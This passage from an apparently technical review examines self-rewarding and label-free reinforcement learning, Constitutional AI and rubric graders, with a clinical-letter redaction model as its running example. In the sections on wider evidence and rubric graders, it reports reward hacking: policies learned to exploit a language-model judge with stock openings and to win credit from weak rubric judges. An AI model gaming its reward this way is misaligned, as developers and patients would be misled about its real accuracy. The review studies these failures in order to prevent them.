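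Zhang notes that this grader still separated right from wrong on average, so J was positive. In that case, Rad and colleagues' theory predicts that wrong programs won't multiply and will eventually die out. They didn't multiply, even in 800-step runs with two other models. But in two of the three model families, their share of the rewards didn't shrink over the main 400 steps. The untrained models already made the same characteristic errors, so training seems to have preserved old mistakes instead of teaching new ones.

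The study gives good evidence that an average can hide reward errors concentrated in certain exercises, but only weak evidence that it also hides damage to a model's ability on such exercises. On new exercises marked as leaky, the main model did 1.6 points worse with the leaky rewards, but a second model did 1.4 points better. Zhang treats both results as exploratory.

A small average effect would also be less reassuring in redaction. If training with a leaky grader raised the share of letters with a miss by 0.75 percentage points, there would be 7.5 more leaks per 1,000 letters. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, those leaks would do as much harm as 750 false alarms.

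### The wider evidence

In their October 2026 survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi also find that the structure of reward errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while over-rewards that the policy can learn to trigger can cause plateaus or collapse. In one extreme case, a policy trained against a language-model judge learned that the judge rewarded openings such as "Thought Process:", and 94% of the policy's outputs became just those words. Systematic errors that the policy can't exploit usually reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

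One study in that last group resembles self-grading because it replaced correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The survey also describes an attempt to use error rates to correct the rewards, which failed on this kind of error even with the true rates.

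Some results don't fit the J formula. Flipping the rewards on 40% of questions gives a J of 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the flips. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped, although the formula gives a J of 0.4 and predicts slower learning. Even random rewards, with a J of zero, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about whether the training algorithm strengthened the model's existing behaviors or the test questions were already in its training data. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards, so results from one model family may not carry over to another.

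The evidence is seriously limited because 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and the trained models rarely had more than 32 billion parameters. Several central results come from a single training run or a single pairing of policy and judge. Gupta and Joshi consider the largest gap to be theoretical, since the J analysis has no counterpart for errors that depend on the content of the response, such as those produced by a shared blind spot.

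## Gains and collapse in self-rewarding training

In self-rewarding training, the model being trained produces its own reward, so the errors in the reward change as it learns. On mathematics problems, the best methods achieve most of the improvement that comes from training with true answers. But many runs lose their gains with longer training, because the process makes common answers more frequent whether they are right or wrong. In redaction, the model is most at risk of ceasing to detect the names that it notices only occasionally.

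### The main procedures and their results

In 2024, Yuan and colleagues used their judging prompt in repeated rounds of training, in which each updated model wrote and graded the answers for the next round. Meta-Rewarding, a follow-up from the same year, also had the model judge its own judgements to improve its grading. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that experiments with such loops tend to show large gains in the early rounds and then a plateau.

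Many later methods, such as TTRL and Intuitor, take the reward from votes or confidence instead. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with their own, GMAE, in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*. They trained four models on mathematics problems and averaged the scores over eight tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming. The GMAE column gives the best of its three versions.

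| Model | Untrained | Intuitor | TTRL | GMAE | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11.9 | 14.3 | 18.4 | 21.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.2 | 24.9 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7 | 31.6 | 34.5 | 38.0 | 40.9 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 15.8 | 18.7 | 23.5 | 26.2 | 27.4 |

TTRL achieved between 52% and 66% of the gain from true answers, and GMAE between 76% and 90%.

GMAE reduces the role of luck in voting. Whether an answer wins depends on which other rollouts are in its group. When Wang and colleagues placed the same correct answer in 100 different groups, it earned the reward in some but not others, so training would sometimes have discouraged it. GMAE samples 32 rollouts and updates the model on 16 of them. For each of the 16, it draws up to 10,000 possible sets of other rollouts from the pool, calculates how often the answer would win, and averages the advantage accordingly.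 Over five repeated runs, the variation in the final score was 0.48 points with GMAE, compared with 0.69 with TTRL.

These scores probably overstate what a developer without labels would get. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy every 20 steps on a validation set with known answers and reported results for the best checkpoint. A hospital without labelled letters could not use this check to decide when to stop training. Several of the competing methods improved and then declined sharply during training, so the table shows them near their peak.

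### Sharpening what the model already prefers

He and colleagues explain both the gains and the decline as sharpening, meaning that training concentrates the model's probability on the answers it already favours. They prove this for majority voting with a penalty for drift. If the majority answer has probability p, and β is the strength of the penalty, one fully optimised round would raise p to

p × e^(1/β) / (p × e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

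This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Real updates increase the odds by less, but the answer's probability p still approaches 1 as long as the majority stays the same and each update raises p. This holds whether or not the majority is right. If each round doubled the majority answer's odds, a minority answer that started at 20% would fall to 11%, then 6%, then 3%.

He et al. trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases the model became more confident in its first answer, whether right or wrong. It switched from a wrong answer to a right one in two cases and from right to wrong in one.

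Training can still help with other problems. The team also trained the model separately on six problems for which its highest-reward answer was mostly wrong. The model became more confident in those errors, but it also began to correctly answer two problems outside the training set that it had previously got wrong. Presumably, it had already favoured the right approach to those two problems but hadn't used it reliably. Similarly, training might make a redactor better at handling ordinary phone numbers but more certain that an unusual surname is harmless.

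### What the theoretical guarantees cover

Fu and colleagues give guarantees for repeated self-rewarding, where the reward is the model's own log-probability for an answer. The guarantees depend on the starting model through κ₀, which is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of the model's most likely answer. A confident model has a κ₀ close to 1. But if a model gives its preferred next word 90% probability at each step, its preferred 100-word answer has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, so κ₀ is about 38,000.

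They first prove that a single round can fail however it is designed. In the hardest cases, the share of prompts on which the new model gives its own top answer a probability of 50% or less is at least roughly

√(κ₀ × log(number of candidate models) / n),

where n is the number of training samples. A hesitant starting model therefore needs a very large sample.

For T rounds, they prove an upper limit on the share of prompts where the top answer has a probability of 1 − δ or less. Leaving out logarithmic factors, it is

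1 / (γ × δ × √n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(n × c))^((T−1)/2)].

Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives its top answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest gap, in log-probability, between its top two answers. Both must be above zero, and the set of candidate models must include the ideal result of each update. The term with κ₀ shrinks exponentially as T grows, so Fu and colleagues conclude that repetition overcomes a poor start.

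That conclusion seems too strong. Because c also covers the starting model, κ₀ can't exceed 1/c, so the shrinking term is never larger than the one before it. More rounds can therefore at most halve the limit. If the starting model is very unsure on even one prompt, c is small, and more rounds can't remove that penalty.

The guarantee also covers only the model's confidence, not whether its answers are correct, so a model that leaves a patient's surname in place with 99% certainty counts as a success. He et al. describe much the same shift towards the model's own top answer, but treat it as a cause of collapse when that answer is wrong.

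### The self-confirming loop

Tan and colleagues call this process a self-confirming loop and measure three features of it. Suppose 12 of 16 rollouts wrongly leave a name unmasked and the other four mask it.

The first measure, noise, is the average distance between the reward used and the oracle reward. Majority voting gives 1 to the twelve wrong rollouts and 0 to the four right ones, so the noise is 1, the maximum. A softer rule rewards each rollout with its answer's share of the votes, so the wrong rollouts get 0.75, the right ones get 0.25, and the noise is 0.75. In mathematics, when the majority is wrong, there are usually other wrong answers that correctly get 0. A decision to mask or leave has only two options, so when the majority is wrong, every reward in the group is wrong.

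The second measure, coupling, is 1 minus the average distance between the reward used and the reward that the policy's own rule would assign. It is 1 when a single model rewards itself. The third, skew, is total under-reward divided by total over-reward, minus the ratio that random errors would produce. A negative skew means the errors tend towards over-reward. In this example the skew is zero because the vote has reversed every reward, so a developer would have to consider the skew together with the noise.

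To separate the three effects, Tan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on synthetic arithmetic and added errors to the correct rewards. More noise slowed learning, lowered final accuracy and eventually caused collapse. At the same noise level, accuracy was lower when the errors tended to be over-rewards. Stronger coupling helped when the majority was right and hurt when the majority was wrong.

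They also worked in the other direction, starting from ordinary majority-vote training and repairing some of its reward errors.

| Errors repaired during training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.6% |
| 10% of over-rewards | 66.6% |
| 30% of over-rewards | 75.4% |
| 50% of over-rewards | 83.1% |
| All over-rewards | 96.0% |
| All under-rewards | 74.8% |

Repairing 30% of the over-rewards helped about as much as repairing every under-reward. This suggests that even a partial outside check could be valuable if it finds rewarded mistakes. It doesn't show that each over-reward does more damage than an under-reward, since over-rewards were also more common.

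The main comparison used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already specialised in mathematics, with 16 rollouts per problem. The table gives averages over six competition-style tests.

| Source of reward | Average accuracy | At least one right answer in 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Self-judging | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Share of votes | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
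| Intuitor | 33.7 | 48.3 |
| Co-rewarding | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| RLER | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| True answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

In one case, self-judging cut accuracy almost in half. Tan and colleagues report that it raised accuracy in three of five combinations of model and training data and lowered it in the other two. Judging reduced the coupling overall, but the coupling could still be strong on wrong answers, as one would expect from a shared blind spot.

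The last column is more worrying for redaction. Every self-rewarding method made the model less likely to produce at least one right answer in eight attempts than it was before training, even when average accuracy rose. The training made common right answers more frequent but eliminated some rare ones. Only training with true answers improved both measures.

### How RLER weakens the loop

Tan and colleagues' method, RLER, trains several copies of a model, which score one another's outputs. The main experiment used two initially identical copies.

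1. Each copy produces eight rollouts for a problem, and the software pools all 16.
2. The software averages the copies' vote shares to find the most common answer. It also estimates how reliable that answer is, using the votes and the probabilities that the copies gave to their words.
3. The reward mixes the majority rule with the softer rule that pays each answer its share of the votes. The more reliable the majority looks, the more weight its rule gets.
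4. The software selects which rollouts to learn from, taking fewer from the majority answer when the copies disagree.
5. Each copy trains on a different part of the problem set, which helps to keep their errors different. After training, the software merges the copies into one model.

When the majority was wrong, the selection step lowered the noise from 65.5% to 50.5%. On the arithmetic problems, majority voting by a single model reached 57.4%, voting across copies reached 67.6%, and the full method reached 71.5%, so most of the improvement came from the extra copies. True answers gave 93.2% on these problems, and the gap between that result and the full method was much wider than in the main comparison. Two copies need about twice the memory of one.

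The copies probably make more similar errors than unrelated models would. Pooling their votes improved accuracy over the average copy by 4.9 percentage points midway through training but by only 2.1 points at the end. RLER can't correct the error when both copies usually miss a name. If one copy masks a name 20% of the time and the other 30%, the pooled vote still favours leaving it unmasked. Both parts of the mixed reward are then higher for leaving the name than for masking it, whatever their weights.

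### When collapse comes

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems to test how long self-rewarding can continue. At first, training with majority voting matched or exceeded training with true answers. Then test accuracy fell while the vote-based reward kept rising. The team varied the sampling temperature, batch size, drift penalty and number of rollouts across five kinds of self-reward, and performance eventually declined in nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

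The kind of reward affected how the model failed. Rewarding the probability of a whole answer led to very short answers, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty led to repetition, because repeated words are easy to predict. Performance declined most slowly with majority voting and the measure used by Intuitor.

The model remained stable for 600 steps when trained on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed when trained on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small training set changes the model's behaviour only locally. After 600 steps, a model trained on 32 problems had drifted about half as far from its starting point as one trained on 512.

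The researchers then chose 32 problems on which the majority vote was almost always wrong. After 100 training steps, the vote was wrong on all of them, yet scores on two separate mathematics tests had improved. Training this way is safe only if the model's answers to the training problems don't matter. If a hospital trained a model on 32 letters and then used it to redact those same letters, the redactions would contain the errors that training had made permanent.

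The starting model also made a large difference. In a test with settings chosen to bring on collapse quickly, seven models took between 14 and 195 steps to collapse. Those that lasted longer also gained more from later training with true answers, so He and colleagues propose the number of steps before collapse as a quick way to choose a model. The test requires true answers, although they describe it as needing none, because they define collapse as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones.

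Self-judging did better in an experiment where checking was easy. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target, so the model could check an answer by doing the arithmetic, whereas there is no similarly easy way to check a letter for missed names. The rewards became less accurate around step 200 as the policy began to exploit the grader, but they later recovered, and true performance kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the model improved from just over 60% to more than 80%.

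### Why more problems can make collapse worse

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes a mechanism for the effect of dataset size. It also describes an extreme case from Shafayat and colleagues (2025), in which a self-trained model ended up giving the same answer to every problem. Sharpening the model's answers to each problem separately wouldn't produce that result, because different problems start with different majority answers.

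In Ding's model, every problem has two possible answers, and the policy's preference between them has two parts, one specific to that problem and one shared by all problems. With N problems, each problem-specific part gets 1/N of the training signal, while the shared part gets a contribution from every problem. A small shared preference grows as long as the policy is undecided, which for groups of three rollouts means that each answer has a probability between 21% and 79%. With few problems, the policy settles on an answer to each one before the shared preference becomes large, but with many, the shared preference has time to reverse the policy's answers on the minority of problems where it leaned the other way.

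The number of problems at which this happens is roughly proportional to 1/λ², where λ is the strength of the shared part. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and a mildly confident starting policy, that number was about 536. Accuracy stayed near its initial 80% with fewer problems, but with more it fell to 50% while the self-assigned reward approached its maximum.

Unlike redaction decisions, Ding's simulated problems start out evenly divided between the two answers. Suppose that, of 1,000 spans, the policy leans towards leaving 950 unmasked and towards masking 50, with equal confidence. Under Ding's equations, with λ = 0.1, the shared push towards leaving is nine times as strong as each sensitive span's own push towards masking. The policy would start shifting those 50 spans towards leaving at the first step, even without a random imbalance. This extends Ding's model to a case the paper doesn't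 simulate, and the real value of λ for a language model redacting letters is unknown.

Ding also trained a small neural network to compare sums of digits. A version designed without a shared direction never collapsed, but nearly every run collapsed after Ding added a strong shared direction. These results are good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory didn't predict individual outcomes well. One network that was safe according to the theory still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding did not test a pretrained language model.

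One remedy in the paper rewards the policy for using both answers equally often overall. This stopped the network from giving the same answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on a different arbitrary rule. Ding warns against using this remedy when the true answers are very uneven. In a collection where 5% of spans are sensitive, it would push the policy towards masking half of all spans.

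### Keeping rare answers alive

Another approach is to give unusual answers a bonus. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (November 2026), Hwang and Hwang calculated how large this bonus must be to outweigh the reward for agreeing with the majority. Their bonus for an answer is the negative logarithm of its share of the group, multiplied by a coefficient. In a group of eight with one dissenter, the dissenter's bonus exceeds the others' by log 7, or 1.95, times the coefficient. The others earn 1 point for agreeing, so the dissenter earns more when the coefficient exceeds 1/1.95, or 0.51. In a group of 16, the threshold is 0.37. These thresholds apply when the training code adds the bonus before group normalisation. A bonus added afterwards must be about two to three times as large.

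Hwang and Hwang tested this on 128 mathematics problems, chosen so that the initial majority was wrong on half of them. They counted a problem as collapsed when at least 95% of the answers were the same. After 200 steps of plain majority voting, between 66% and 79% of the problems they could assess had collapsed. Adding a bonus with a coefficient of 0.6 before normalisation reduced that to at most 2%, but adding it after normalisation didn't prevent collapse.

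The bonus preserved right answers but lowered single-attempt accuracy. The model found at least one right answer in 32 attempts on 71.0% of problems with the bonus, compared with 56.1% without it. Single-attempt accuracy was 35.4% before training, 36.5% after training with the bonus, and 48.1% after training without it. When a separate model picked the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 60.3% for the untrained model, 56.9% with the bonus, and 52.6% without it. Self-rewarding may therefore be worse than no training if a developer has a good way to choose among samples.

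Hwang and Hwang also prove, for a simplified policy, that a bonus treating all answers alike never changes their order. The bonus can keep a minority answer available but can't make it the majority answer.

These results seem to contradict those of He and colleagues, who found 128 problems to be safe, because the two teams define collapse differently. He and colleagues look for falling accuracy, while Hwang and Hwang look for problems on which the model has stopped producing alternatives. Without the bonus, Hwang and Hwang's model collapsed by their definition even though its single-attempt accuracy rose by nearly 13 points. Their definition is more useful for redaction because a rare alternative may be the one that protects a patient.

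Researchers also disagree about whether collapse is inevitable. In one study, He and colleagues argue that it is when rewards come only from the model itself. Wang and colleagues report that GMAE improved steadily without collapsing, but their runs lasted only about 211 steps, well short of the 1,000 that the most stable setting lasted in the other study. RLER is stronger evidence against inevitability because Tan and colleagues found that it improved smoothly from 8,000 to about a million training samples. But RLER uses more than one model, so He and colleagues' argument may not apply to it.

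The studies also differ on which reward is best. Intuitor slightly outperformed majority voting in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but did worse on all four models in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### What majority voting does to rare detections

A hypothetical calculation shows how the voting rule affects redaction. Suppose each of 16 rollouts independently has a 20% chance of flagging a subtle name. On average, about three flag it. At least nine do so in only 0.15% of groups, or about one in 680, so the majority vote almost always treats the name as harmless.

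When three of 16 rollouts flag the name, majority voting rewards the 13 that left it in place. Under GRPO, those 13 get an advantage of +0.48 and the three that found the name get −2.08, so training makes flags even rarer. A rule that masks anything at least one rollout flags would have caught the name 97% of the time before training. Once training has cut each rollout's chance of flagging the name to 2%, the same rule catches it only 28% of the time.

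Lower voting thresholds cause more false alarms. Suppose a collection has 10 such names and 950 harmless spans, and each rollout flags any given harmless span 1% of the time. With a cost ratio of 100, the expected results are as follows.

| Flags needed out of 16 | Subtle names caught | Misses | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.2% | 0.3 | 141 | 169 |
| 2 | 85.9% | 1.4 | 10 | 151 |
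| 3 | 64.8% | 3.5 | 0.5 | 352 |
| 9 (majority) | 0.15% | 10 | 0 | 999 |

Requiring two flags leads to slightly less total harm from misses and false alarms than requiring one, and either rule leads to far less than requiring a majority. Requiring one flag is better than requiring two when a miss is more than about 116 times as bad as a false alarm.

A cost-based rule could also replace the majority vote as the source of the reward. For example, the training code could treat a span as sensitive whenever at least two rollouts flag it. Majority voting reinforces flagging a span if the model initially flags it more than 50% of the time, and discourages it if the rate is lower. For prompts with a single span and standard GRPO, the two-flag rule lowers that threshold to about 6%. Training would push the subtle name at 20% towards always being flagged and the harmless spans at 1% towards never being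 flagged. But a harmless span that starts at 10% would become a permanent false alarm.

A one-flag rule is much riskier in training than in use. It would reward the flagging rollouts in every group where the rollouts disagree, so the model would gradually learn to always mask any span it ever flags. With enough training, it could redact nearly everything. With a cost ratio of 500, a developer might therefore train with a two-flag rule and apply the one-flag rule only to the finished model's outputs.

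Of these experiments, Hwang and Hwang's comes closest to testing the idea, since their bonus also protects minority answers. The bonus rewards rarity regardless of how serious each kind of error is, so it would preserve rare false alarms along with rare detections. Neither the bonus nor a lower voting threshold helps with a name that no rollout flags.

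## Training on written principles

Votes and confidence scores reward what the model already tends to do. Written principles add an outside standard, because people decide in advance what a good output looks like. But a model still has to apply the principles, and it can overlook things while doing so. The best-known method, Constitutional AI, comes from research on handling harmful requests, which has much in common with redaction.

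### Refusal as a task with unequal costs

An AI assistant receives many harmless requests and a few harmful ones. Answering a harmful request is a miss, and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A miss can do far more damage, for instance by helping someone build a weapon, but harmless requests are so common that false alarms add up. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that an assistant that always answers "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

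Refusal is probably easier to grade than redaction. An assistant can explain its objection or answer only the safe part of a request, while a redactor must either mask a span or leave it. A grader of refusals also judges one request and one answer, and doesn't have to search a whole letter for misses.

### How Constitutional AI works

Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, started with a model that they had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. They then followed six steps:

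1. The helpful model answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies.
2. The same model criticises its answer according to a written principle and rewrites it. It does this four times per prompt, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of 16.
3. The developers train a pretrained model to imitate the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A feedback model reads both answers and a principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the less harmful one.
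5. The developers train a preference model, a network that scores answers, on these probabilities.
6. Reinforcement learning trains the model from step 3 to earn high scores from the preference model.

Only step 2 is strictly self-grading. The feedback model in step 4 is usually a pretrained language model, not the policy. The policy then trains against a finished preference model, so the reward doesn't change as the policy changes, unlike in majority voting.

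People provided no labels for harmfulness, but they wrote the principles, the worked examples shown to the models and 42,496 of the 182,831 harmful prompts. They also judged which answer was more helpful in 135,296 comparisons. The developers trained the preference model on these and on 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness labelled by an AI.

People therefore judged helpfulness, which falls when a model refuses needlessly, while a model judged harm. For redaction, these roles should be reversed. A model can fairly easily check whether a visible mask is needed, so human effort would be better spent finding misses.

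### What the original study found

Crowdworkers compared answers from the different models, and Bai and colleagues converted the workers' choices into relative scores. The models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback, both overall and at a given level of helpfulness. These scores rank the models but don't give a miss rate or a false-alarm rate.

The team's previous assistant, trained on human judgements of both helpfulness and harm, often gave canned refusals on sensitive topics. Crowdworkers had rewarded such evasive answers. The new assistant was almost never evasive and usually explained its objections. Part of its advantage came from a change in the test, because crowdworkers were now instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

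With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, though the team judged this only by reading samples.

Limiting the feedback model's confidence also helped. When that model reasoned step by step, it gave probabilities close to 0 or 1, and the policy learned to give more extreme answers. Bai and colleagues got the best results by clamping every probability to between 40% and 60%. In redaction, such labels would carry little information about how serious an error was, because a letter that leaks a home address and one with a slightly doubtful mask would both get a label of at least 40%.

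### A replication with a small model

A hospital that trains a redactor on its own computers would probably use a much smaller model than the original, which had 52 billion parameters. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated the procedure with Llama 3-8B, which has 8 billion. Zhang first trained the model on 10,000 of its own revised conversations, then on 5,000 pairs of answers. GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair, so the model did not grade itself in that step. Zhang also replaced reinforcement learning against a preference model with DPO, which trains directly on the preferred and rejected answers.

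| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| Helpfulness, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

Misses fell by about two-fifths but remained common. Average helpfulness fell by 9.8%, mostly in the second turn of the conversation.

The final model also showed signs of collapse, repeating the same polite sentences at the end of some answers. Zhang traced this to the first stage, where many of the model's revisions contained repeated emojis that it then learned to imitate. This differs from collapse in label-free training, where the policy drives up its own reward. The repetition may also have lowered the helpfulness scores, so the 9.8% drop doesn't measure how many harmless requests the model refused.

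Zhang concludes that the ability to self-improve emerges only in larger models. The evidence doesn't establish this, because the experiment tested only one model size and Zhang suggests that cleaning the revisions might fix the problem. Cleaning would be harder for redaction than deleting repeated emojis, because something would have to find the missed surnames before a program could remove the revisions that teach the model to leave them in the letter.

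### How developers use written rules now

Constitutions have become much longer. The 2026 revision of the constitution for Anthropic's Claude models has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). The researchers made training data from it with a single model, Claude Opus 5, which wrote, rewrote and scored the text. A longer list isn't always necessary, though. *C3AI* (2025) describes an effective constitution built from only 15 of 58 candidate principles.

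In Constitutional AI, the principles shape the training labels, but the developers don't teach the final model their text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach a model the text of its safety rules. A model first receives the relevant rules with each prompt and reasons about them before answering. The developers then remove the rules from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, a reward model that is given the rules scores the answers. OpenAI reports that the resulting model, o1, gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests than models such as GPT-4o.

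The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a method closer to self-rewarding training for Kimi K2, a large open model it released in 2025. For tasks that no program can check, the model compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them using written rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some are meant to prevent the model from gaming the reward, and human annotators wrote others for particular tasks. The developers first used preference data to train the model as a judge. During reinforcement learning, they kept updating the judge with results from tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics. It is unclear whether better judgement in mathematics would help the model notice a surname.

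Other developers use written rules to train a separate filter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, listed permitted and restricted kinds of content, had a language model generate examples of each, and trained classifiers on them. The permitted examples were essential for limiting false alarms. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), harmless prompts close to the boundary of a rule outnumber harmful ones, making up 47.9% of the 1.26 million training records compared with 35.0%. The developer of a redaction tool could similarly pair letters about a patient called Baker with letters about a baker.

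Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives both error rates for the first version of the classifiers. In tests, they cut the success rate of requests designed to get past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of harmless queries rose by 0.38 percentage points. Whether the classifiers are worthwhile depends on how common such requests are. If one request in 100,000 is designed this way, the classifiers prevent about 0.8 misses and cause 380 false alarms per 100,000 requests, which is worthwhile if a miss is more than about 470 times as bad as a false alarm.

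The second version refuses 0.05% of harmless queries. Anthropic measured this version's misses differently, as serious failures that testers found per thousand attempts (0.005), so the two versions' miss rates aren't directly comparable.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set the threshold of their main classifier during development so that it flagged 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. This fixes the false-alarm rate and accepts whatever misses remain, the reverse of the Neyman-Pearson cap described earlier. Another classifier, which uses less computation, screens everything first and passes about 10% of traffic to the main one. Its threshold can be much lower because a false alarm there only adds some computation. A redactor could use the same arrangement, with a low-compute first stage that passes on any span that might be sensitive.

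Developers also change the operating point as the stakes change. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with safeguards tuned to be cautious. They sometimes flag harmless requests, and they send queries to a less capable model in under 5% of sessions on average. For biology, Anthropic began with a very broad classifier and planned to refine it after release. False alarms can still be concentrated in particular tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model 100% of the time on one benchmark, ProgramBench.

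### How rubric graders err

A rubric divides a written standard into criteria, and a judge marks each one as met or unmet. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the judge is weak. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three frontier models provided the reference verdicts.

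The earlier table of graders included this weak judge's figures for medical criteria, 10.3% wrongly credited and 6.8% wrongly denied. Gupta and Joshi list these as false-positive and false-negative rates, but they are shares of all criteria, since they and the 82.9% on which judge and panel agreed add up to 100%. Calculating the usual false-positive and false-negative rates requires separate totals for unmet and met criteria. If 30% of the criteria were actually met, for example, the judge would have credited about 15% of the unmet ones and denied about 23% of the met ones. It would then be stricter than it appears from the original figures.

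Training made wrong credits more common when the judge was weak. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues calculated what share of the judge's newly credited criteria the whole panel rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% without an upward trend. The weak judge's reward kept rising after the panel's reward had peaked. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) likewise points out that any rubric score used as the reward is bound to rise, so its developers re-scored the answers with two outside judges.

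In 36.0% of the wrong credits, a criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that satisfied only some of them, even though the grading instructions required every part to be met. This matters for redaction because a criterion such as "the letter contains no patient identifiers" has as many parts as the letter has identifiers, so a judge might approve a letter with nine of ten names masked. The strong judge made about one-seventh as many wrong credits, but the kinds of mistakes occurred in nearly the same proportions.

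Rubrics also tend to reward including desired content more than avoiding errors or unwanted content. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined, the first kind of criterion carried 90.2% of the weight and the second kind 8.6%. Training raised the share of the first kind that the model satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Even with the strong judge, frontier models judging without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of medical prompts, mainly because the trained model's answers were longer and less accurate.

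The main requirement in redaction is that no sensitive text remains, which is the neglected kind of criterion. A developer could turn this into something a judge can look for, such as "the surname in the signature is masked", but only by already knowing where the surnames are. The survey by Gupta and Joshi cites a related result from medicine, in which a policy trained with rubrics written without reference answers scored 32.0 on a health benchmark, compared with 35.9 when the rubrics were written with them.

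Policies don't find every weakness in a judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that adds known biases to a judge and studies when policies learn to exploit them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment of this type in which policies exploited six of eight biases, after 68 to 478 steps, but never the other two.

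Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no outside judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the software measures how much less probable those answers are without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to follow the rubric unprompted. In all four main runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and showed roughly when to stop training. But if a redactor overlooks a surname even with the rubric in its prompt, the gap can be zero while the name remains in the letter.

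### Whether a rule improves detection

A rule such as "when in doubt, redact" mainly lowers the threshold for redaction. In the earlier collection of 1,000 spans, lowering it from 50% to 1% cuts the expected misses from 3 to 0.2 and raises the false alarms from 3 to about 60. At a cost ratio of 100, this is a large improvement, but the model is no better at telling sensitive spans from harmless ones. It would still miss a surname that it rates at 0.02%, because that is below even the 1% threshold.

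Much of the evidence on refusals also fits a change of threshold. In Bai and colleagues' study, each further revision made answers score higher on harmlessness but lower on helpfulness. Using more principles didn't raise the harmlessness scores, whereas larger models were better at identifying harm. Zhang's replication also reduced one error but lowered helpfulness. OpenAI's result is the main exception, because o1 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o, and a change of threshold alone can't reduce both. But o1 also reasons at length before answering and differs from GPT-4o in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the rules.

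Rules can improve detection when they supply information that the model lacks. A redaction model may detect a patient's rare job and small home town but miss that together they identify the patient. A rule covering such combinations would change which spans the model treats as risky. The result still depends on the model applying the rule. In a study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 18 judges graded difficult, disputed rubric items with balanced accuracy ranging from 55.65% to 84.81%, where guessing would give 50%.

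A rule is much less useful for an item that the grader doesn't notice, though it might stop training from making misses more common. In the earlier example, the grader with a blind spot accepted 85% of correct letters and 90% of letters with a miss, because it sometimes objected to a correct mask. If "when in doubt, redact" removed those objections, the grader would accept 90% of both. J for misses would rise from −0.05 to 0, so training would no longer favour the leak, but it wouldn't favour the mask either. The grader would probably also object less to needless masks, which would make false alarms more common.

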